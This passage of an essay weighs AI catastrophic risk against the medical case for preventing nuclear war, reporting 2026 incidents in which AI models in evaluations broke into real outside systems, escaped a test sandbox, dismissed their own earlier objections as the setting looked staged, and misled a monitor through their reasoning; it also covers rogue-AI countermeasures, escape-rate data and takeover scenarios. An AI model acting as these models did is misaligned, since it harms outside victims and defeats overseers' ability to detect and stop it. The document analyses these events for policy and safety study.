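The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model found a document with instructions for a fictional company's programmers to install software that didn't exist. If the model published something harmful under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers get their software, the fictional company's machines would install it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money to buy a number, failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Early on, the model had written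 that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

Anthropic found these cases only because an accident at OpenAI prompted it to check its own records. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its check on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July it contacted the victims. The two organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. In August Anthropic found the fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. A wider search found no others as serious.

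A person watching could easily have stopped any of these attacks, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but hardly anyone did. Apart from PyPI's automatic removal of the software, the attacks seem to have ended only because the exercise ended or, in one case, because the model recognised that its target was real. That recognition was partly luck, since the research model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the same run.

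As with any data theft, the repairs are incomplete. A company can change a stolen password and restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't make copied data secret again.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked with other AI agents or pursued goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate. A fifth case, which the British government's AI Security Institute reported in August, also involved Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given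 the model internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

### The Australian health data portal

The break-in that Armitage mentions in his letter to doctors began when OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a public website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

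OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, though investigations were continuing (*Press conference*, 2026). The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
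| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

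Services Australia confirmed the flaw four days after its staff read the email, and had already begun strengthening the site's defences. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the break-in and another four to report it. The technical damage was small and quickly repaired, so almost all the risk came from the delay. A more harmful agent could have used those 12 weeks to take patient data or move into other systems.

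The breach may have extended beyond Medicare. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to Australian government websites, in the plural. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

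This was an attack on a health agency, but doctors played no part in ending it. Having more or fewer nurses or beds would not have changed the outcome.

### Stopping an AI system that has spread

In all of these cases the model was running on computers that the people responsible for it could switch off. Stopping it would be much harder if it had copied itself to computers elsewhere. An open-weight model would also be harder to stop, because anyone can download it and its developer cannot recall the copies.

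The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The incidents of 2026 fall well short of that. Because the definition itself makes loss of control close to untreatable, it can't be used to show that a response would fail. According to the report, existing systems as of February 2026 were not yet capable of causing such an event, though they were getting better at relevant skills such as working for long periods without help. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

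In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined the hardest case, in which an AI system had spread across the world's computers, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered three responses the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power lines below. Nobody knows how well this would work. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless, metal-clad building would cut the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000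 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate, which would cause the war that doctors have been trying to prevent since 1962. Even without retaliation, people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI system, and the system might recover from a protected backup.

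The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer breaks into three methods:

- **Stopping traffic between networks.** The companies that run the internet's backbone could all withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and they would have to act together.
- **Disabling the address book.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail within a day. People depend on names, however, while an AI system could simply use the numbers.
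- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. More than a thousand exchange points exist, along with private links and satellites, so some traffic would get through.

An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI system. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer, and coordinate that work without the internet. Meanwhile payments, public safety and parts of the electricity supply might fail. Disconnected hospitals would then have patients harmed by the shutdown itself.

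Vermeer's third option is to fight the system with other software. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would find and delete copies of the system. Neither exists in a form suited to this task, and software designed to spread and change by itself could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that this shows the "paramount importance" of preventing the situation altogether. Doctors used the same reasoning when they argued that nuclear war had to be prevented because they could not adequately treat the casualties. Vermeer's argument is persuasive for the case he chose.

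But this case is like that of a patient in the last stage of an illness. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and non-technical ones. He says these measures are probably essential to an overall strategy, and would probably be better than a pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. He also asks for planning before a crisis and research into further options, which would make little sense if he thought response was hopeless. As with AIDS in 1985, the lack of a treatment today doesn't show that work on one would be wasted.

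### Would anyone be left?

If an AI catastrophe caused human extinction, no treatment would be possible. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, tried to describe a scenario in which it was clearly possible for an AI system to cause extinction. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

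People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some on remote islands that could refuse visitors. According to the study, nuclear war is also unlikely to kill everyone, but the climate scenario is a more serious risk. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable. Somebody would have to manufacture and release that much gas without being stopped.

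An AI system could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and could keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. The study concluded that this would be immensely difficult, but could not rule it out. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article for general readers, that pandemics and nuclear war still seem to him more tangible concerns.

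If this is right, most AI catastrophes would leave a great many survivors, and preparations such as stored food and spare power equipment would be worthwhile. The study is less reassuring about an AI system that had already taken control of governments and armies. Such a system wouldn't need to kill everyone before people could react, and could take centuries to do it. The difficulty of causing extinction protects people only while they have enough power to resist, and in this case they would already have lost that power.

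### Plans for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found very little emergency preparation for AI comparable to hospitals' rehearsals for train crashes or cities' rehearsals for floods. Governments and companies had no common understanding of which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Companies' published safety policies contained no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls might be insufficient, and containment might fail altogether if an AI system gained a lot of resources before anyone noticed.

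They recommended a shared definition, agreed procedures for raising the alarm, regular exercises, and containment measures that people could use quickly. They also asked governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

The Australian case, a year later, shows how easy some of this would be. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. A list of telephone numbers and a reporting deadline could have saved weeks. They would not stop an AI system that had already spread around the world, but they might get a warning to the right people while the system could still be stopped.

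RAND has also simulated a more serious emergency. In an exercise from its *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior officials advising the American president after a cyberattack on much of the world. According to RAND, they learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. Working out who was responsible became one of their main needs, because a hostile country and a program that nobody controls require very different responses.

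In medicine, treatment usually depends on a diagnosis. Working out what an escaped AI system had done would be harder than the 2026 incidents suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI could establish what had happened because they had records of everything their models had done. An AI system running on stolen computers would leave its developer no such records, and two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents hadn't noticed an intruder.

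### Could people learn from the first failure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give the strictest version of the case for prevention in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point an AI system will become capable of defeating every human attempt to stop it.
2. Before that point, people can study a failure and correct it. After it, a failure is final.
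3. Engineers can test their safety methods only before that point, on systems that could not have won.
4. A method that works on those systems may fail on a more capable one, which has options that no earlier system had.
5. Safety methods therefore have to work the first time it really matters, and engineers rarely manage that with a new technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't fly out to replace a part that behaves differently in space. Bostrom warns about the limits of trial and error for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that experience with weaker systems will transfer badly to stronger ones.

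The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can still learn useful things from earlier failures. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends heavily on a sudden jump in ability, for which the book offers too little support. If ability grows in small steps, the first system that people can't stop will closely resemble the one before it, so lessons from the earlier system should mostly still apply.

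The 2026 incidents allow a partial test, because Anthropic tried to learn from them. It built simulated exercises in which a model could succeed only by doing something forbidden. The table lists five of the eight models Anthropic tested, roughly from oldest to newest. It shows how often each took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, and how often each tried to escape a restricted environment in a separate set of tasks.

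| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell sharply in the newest models, which supports Christiano and Collier, but the results for harmful actions are less encouraging. Mythos 5 did far worse than the models released shortly before it. Its successors improved but still took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks that broader changes in training probably account for the improvement, which wasn't a response to the incidents. It had not been tracking this kind of biased reasoning closely.

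People also didn't learn from the earlier failures in time. Anthropic had described milder versions of the same behaviour in published reports on its models, but its checks before release still didn't reveal how bad the problem had become. Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January, but nobody noticed until August, and in the meantime three other models did similar things. Small failures help only if people find them before the next system arrives, and developers now release new models every few months.

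Another weakness of the tests supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. When the newer models took harmful actions, their output first correctly identified the setting as simulated. The tests therefore do not show how the models would behave in a setting they identified as real. A more capable system might reliably distinguish the two, and its behaviour in tests would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

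The incidents cannot settle the main dispute, however, because no model in them could have resisted being switched off. They all come from a period when people can still correct mistakes. They do show that being able to correct mistakes isn't enough, because people also have to be looking for them.

If an AI system that nobody could stop appeared, engineers and doctors could do little, and the medical argument would hold. Opponents of the argument therefore need to show that people would get a warning before such a system appeared and would act on it. That makes early detection, or secondary prevention in public health terms, the most important kind of response to loss of control.

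### Screening AI systems

In 1968 James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out principles for the WHO, still widely used, on when early detection of a disease is worthwhile. Among other things, the disease should have a recognisable early stage, and doctors should have a suitable test and an accepted treatment, and agree on whom to treat.

At least some forms of loss of control do seem to have an early stage. A model that ignores evidence and breaks rules to finish an exercise is showing a fault that could be far more dangerous in a stronger model. Developers can treat the fault by withdrawing the model or training it differently, but when Somani and colleagues looked for thresholds, they found no agreement on which models need treatment.

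The test is the weak point because it can depend on one AI system to judge others, as Anthropic's wider search did. That search went through 481 million records of model activity in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million records, about 2 per cent. In the second, a Claude model reviewed those records, which were too many for any team of people to read, and found the same four incidents.

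A monitoring system can be misled. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, flagging only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50 per cent. A screening test that misses the most serious cases is a bad one, but this fault seems fixable. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, which block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

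False alarms also limit where monitors can be used. Anthropic doesn't use some of its monitors in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the activity the tests require. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to use a cancer test that sends many healthy people for biopsies.

Detection helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Bowel cancer usually takes years to develop from a harmless growth, so a test every two years catches many cases early. Anthropic took as long as seven months to find its incidents, and OpenAI took nearly two months to find its own. Those delays would be acceptable for a problem that grew over several years. But if an AI system could copy itself to other companies' computers within a day, an alarm would have to go off within hours, and someone with the authority to shut the system down would have to be on duty.

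### Loss of control without an emergency

People could also lose control so gradually that nobody ever had reason to sound an alarm, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They note that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, those institutions could carry on without much regard for what most people wanted.

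People could lose their influence even if no AI system rebelled. A company that kept human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a government that slowed down might fall behind its rivals. The effects could also reinforce one another. As people earned less from work, they would have less money to spend on influencing politics, and governments that relied less on their taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can often neglect their citizens. They argue that the eventual loss of influence could be permanent, and could end in human extinction or something close to it.

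Nuclear war is like a severe injury. Everyone is well until it happens, and afterward many people can't be saved. Gradual disempowerment is more like diabetes or high blood pressure. The patient feels fine for years while the damage builds slowly, so there is no obvious day to act. Treatment works well early on but badly at the end. Doctors do most of their good against such diseases by finding them and keeping them under control before they reach that stage, so "Prevent it, because we cannot treat it" is poor advice for them.

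Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose that researchers measure how much of the economy, government and culture depends on AI rather than people, and that societies limit AI's influence and strengthen people's where the balance shifts too far. But nobody has a test for this comparable to a blood pressure reading. A rising share of work done by AI could mean that people are losing influence, or that they are richer and have more free time.

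Kulveit and colleagues' account is also mainly theoretical. People might vote, while their votes still counted, to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. AI systems that did what people asked could help them notice the problem and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that whoever acts first would be at a competitive disadvantage. A country that kept people in charge of its factories might become poorer than its neighbours and abandon the policy, much as a patient may stop taking tablets that cause side effects today but would prevent a stroke in ten years.

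Limited evidence from medicine suggests how control could become harder to take back. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after they began using it to spot growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that switched its AI off would have doctors who were worse at finding growths than before it was introduced, at least until they had practised again.

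## Can AI catastrophes be prevented as nuclear war can?

The medical argument is that people must prevent nuclear war because nobody could treat its victims. It leaves open how they should prevent it. Two doctors who accepted the argument in 1962 could still disagree about whether to keep the bombs. During the Cold War, both those who wanted to keep nuclear weapons and those who wanted to abolish them claimed to be preventing nuclear war.

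### Deterrence and abolition

The American strategist Bernard Brodie made the case for deterrence in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He wrote that the main purpose of the American military had been to win wars, and that from now on "its chief purpose must be to avert them". A country would do this by keeping enough bombs safe from attack to destroy anyone who struck first. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that war would become less likely if nuclear weapons spread slowly to more countries, because leaders who expect to lose their cities are careful.

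The Canberra Commission, an expert group set up by the Australian government, argued for abolishing nuclear weapons in 1996. Its members, who included a former commander of America's nuclear forces, wrote that the idea of keeping the weapons forever without ever using them, by accident or by decision, "defies credibility". IPPNW agrees, and helped launch the campaign that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

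The Boston casualty figures are consistent with both abolition and deterrence. They may even help deterrence, which works by making war too terrible to start. The two sides disagree mainly about the yearly chance of nuclear war, and history provides little evidence about it. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through the 80 years since 1946 without a nuclear war. Abolitionists point out that the same yearly chance would add up to about 40 per cent over the next 50 years. Supporters of deterrence reply that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight more conventional wars, and would race to rebuild their bombs during one.

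People who fear AI are divided in a similar way. Some want careful companies to build the most capable systems first, and others want nobody to build them. Some strategists have proposed deterrence, in which a government that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. That might restrain a government, but it would do little to restrain a small group with a downloaded model. A doctor who signs a statement that preventing severe harm from AI should be a priority hasn't chosen among these policies.

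### Uranium and chips

The third premise of the medical argument is that prevention can make the catastrophe less likely. For nuclear weapons, treaties and inspections give this premise some support. The table compares what governments would have to do to prevent nuclear war and AI catastrophes.

| | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to prevent | A launch or explosion, and the spread of bombs to more countries | The building of a system nobody can control, or the harmful use of a system that also has many good uses |
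| Who could cause it | Nine states, or possibly a terrorist group that obtained a bomb | A few companies and governments at first, then anyone who can run an open-weight model |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, needed mainly for training |
| How outsiders can check | They count missiles, measure nuclear material and detect test explosions | They can find large data centres, but not easily see what the chips are computing |
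| Whether anyone can undo it | States can dismantle bombs, but can't recall a launched missile | A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies |

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Part of the reason is that bombs need a material that is very hard to make. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium that far takes an industrial plant, which a country can hide for a while but rarely permanently. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this physical bottleneck made controls on the spread of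 nuclear weapons partly enforceable, though costly.

Advanced chips are a bottleneck too, and in one way a tighter one, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips used to train leading models, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A government that controlled those two companies' sales could slow almost anyone's training.

Each new bomb needs more uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, even if its developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it. Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Those chips are easy to rent, and people may soon be able to use a consumer graphics card instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on such a card match the best models within a year. Controls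 on chips can therefore limit who trains the most capable models, but they do much less to limit who uses them later.

Checking compliance is also harder with AI. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy 2,692 missiles, inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed. A large data centre is easy to spot from its power lines and cooling equipment, but these don't show whether its computers are answering patients' questions or training a forbidden model.

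Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier language model. It works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors pick some of the chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They check that each fingerprint matches the developer's record, and repeat small parts of the training to make sure the record is true.

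Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of a country's chips had been used in a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the method needs chips with the right features, and it can't find chips that a country never declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while they were visiting its declared sites.

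### What medicine would give up

Doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons didn't have to weigh the weapons' harm against any benefit to their patients. The main benefit supporters claimed for the bomb was deterrence, which campaigners doubted. Nuclear technology had medical uses, but governments could mostly separate these from weapons. For example, hospitals carry out tens of millions of scans a year with technetium, a radioactive substance that manufacturers once made mainly from bomb-grade uranium. Most manufacturers have switched to uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, with no loss to patients.

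The helpful and harmful uses of AI are harder to separate, because the abilities that make a model useful to a doctor, such as reading research papers and reasoning about disease, could also help someone plan an attack. Restricting AI could therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them.

Microsoft published a striking example of the possible benefit in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case as a doctor would. It first chooses what to ask the patient, then orders tests and revises its ideas as results come in, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters report published by KSL. A program called an orchestrator organises the work by simulating a panel of medical experts.

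The researchers gave the system 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
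| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% (use of references not stated) | – |

A cheaper version scored 81 per cent on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

The gap would probably be smaller in a hospital, where a patient with a baffling illness would normally see several specialists. The doctors in the study were generalists working alone. Journals print such cases because they are unusual, so the 36 per cent doesn't measure how often doctors get ordinary patients right. Nearly all the patients in these cases are also seriously ill, so the cases are a poor test of whether the system would alarm healthy people. A correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows, and EconoTimes points out that the simulation didn't measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center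 in Boston.

Even so, the possible benefit is large. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, estimated that about 371,000 Americans a year die after a wrong or late diagnosis. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save about 37,000 lives a year in the United States alone.

The expected-loss calculation changes when prevention means giving up benefits. In the earlier example, cutting a 1 per cent yearly chance of 100 million deaths by a tenth saved 100,000 expected lives a year. Suppose the only way to achieve that cut is a restriction on AI that also delays treatments that would save 150,000 lives a year. The restriction would then lose 50,000 more lives a year than it saves. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the same restriction would save a million expected lives a year, 850,000 more than the delay loses. The size of the harm made no difference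 to the choice between prevention and response, but it can determine whether a restriction saves lives overall, because the forgone benefits don't grow with it.

How much patients would lose from a restriction also depends on what it covers. A pause on more capable models would leave hospitals free to use existing ones, including the system in Microsoft's study. Patients would lose whatever the next models would have added while the pause lasted. Much of the benefit of current AI hasn't reached patients yet, and hospitals could spend years testing and adopting it during a pause. Patients would lose far more from a ban on all medical AI, but the doctors who signed the statement on severe harm aren't asking for one.

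### Three months behind

A company that offers its model only through its own website can refuse dangerous requests, block suspicious users and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, those safeguards won't stop a determined attacker, who can use the open-weight model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyberattack or potentially dangerous biology tasks in one test. Even if an open-weight model does refuse such tasks, users can download it and retrain it to comply.

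A company's restrictions can work for at most roughly as long as an open-weight model takes to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its developer released the weights a month earlier, and it grew because no better open-weight model had appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

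The gap is wider for cyberattacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study Epoch AI published in October 2026, compared models' abilities in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar result earlier in the year with its own tests, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What was compared | Date | How far behind |
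|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, best Chinese model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, best American model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may be too low. Developers of open-weight models can tune them to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as those tests suggest. A four-month lead would then be nearly eight months. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka notes, and their lead over open-weight models would then be longer than outsiders can measure.

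A lag of a few months can still mean a real difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and found that the length of task closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. A closed model could therefore manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open-weight one could. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if better models exist by then.

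Governments could try to lengthen the gap by forbidding companies to release the weights of dangerous models. According to Mozilla, the American government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban wouldn't have affected Kimi, a Chinese model. If China alone had stopped such releases, the gap on Raschka's measure would have been 177 days instead of 93, because Ergo would have been the best model available. Keeping the gap open for years would require both governments to act, and probably several others. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that it is too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people.

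Restriction may be pointless for abilities that open-weight models already have, since anyone can download those models. But it could still be useful for more dangerous abilities that no model has yet.

### From a pause to a treaty

The simplest proposal is to stop development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform all people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Federspiel and colleagues proposed a similar moratorium on self-improving AGI in 2023.

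The institute presents this as compatible with the benefits of AI. In its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it welcomes AI tools that help people solve pressing problems. A diagnostic program would presumably count as a tool. But Microsoft titled its announcement of the *Science* study *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and a company that makes a general model better at diagnosis may also make it better at everything else. Someone would have to decide which systems still count as tools, and the companies would have a large financial stake in that decision.

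Under a licensing system, a regulator would make that decision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed requiring a licence to deploy the most capable models, or even to develop them. Medicine has long had a similar rule. A company can't sell a new drug until regulators have reviewed evidence that it is safe and works. For AI, a licence to sell would come too late to prevent some harm, such as the 2026 break-ins at outside companies, which happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their models. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by also requiring permission before a company first tries a drug on people.

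A regulator needs a rule for deciding which models require a licence. The rule could set a threshold for what a model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI already use such thresholds, but each company chooses its own tests and judges its own results. A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training is easier to check. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

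But such a number goes out of date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer who stays just under the limit can build a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more developers under the rules.

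Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute followed this reasoning to its conclusion in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit. That leaves inspectors plenty of time. The treaty would also restrict some research, to stop better methods from making the limit useless.

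Sixteen of these chips cost around half a million dollars and fit in a single cabinet, while an enrichment plant fills large halls. No nuclear treaty has had to control anything so small. The limit would be easiest to enforce soon, while a few manufacturers still know where most of their chips went.

A treaty would need the United States and China above all. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union drew up the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together at the height of the Vietnam War, when both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The United States and China might share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on this problem by American and Chinese experts, from a dialogue that began in 2019. It would be much harder for the two countries to agree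 to limit their own most capable systems, since even after the 1968 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals and went on enlarging them for years.

### The case for resilience

Some researchers think all of these measures are misdirected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public services take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk, with defences spread across society instead of concentrated on AI developers. They warn that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

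One of their reasons is that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. The same persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Email filters and bank checks can catch the fraud no matter which model or person wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that limiting AI to a few companies would make everyone depend on the same few models, so one flaw could do damage everywhere. In their later essay, they call controls on the spread of AI brittle because such controls rely on a single chokepoint.

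Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion from the falling cost of AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). If the cost of training a particular ability halves every eight months, a $100 million project costs about $1.6 million four years later. A government that wanted to keep the ability from everyone dangerous would have to watch more people every year, and more closely. Toner therefore recommends making good use of the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of an ability and when it becomes widely available. For example, if a company found that its new model could break into hospital computers, hospitals could use that time to strengthen their security.

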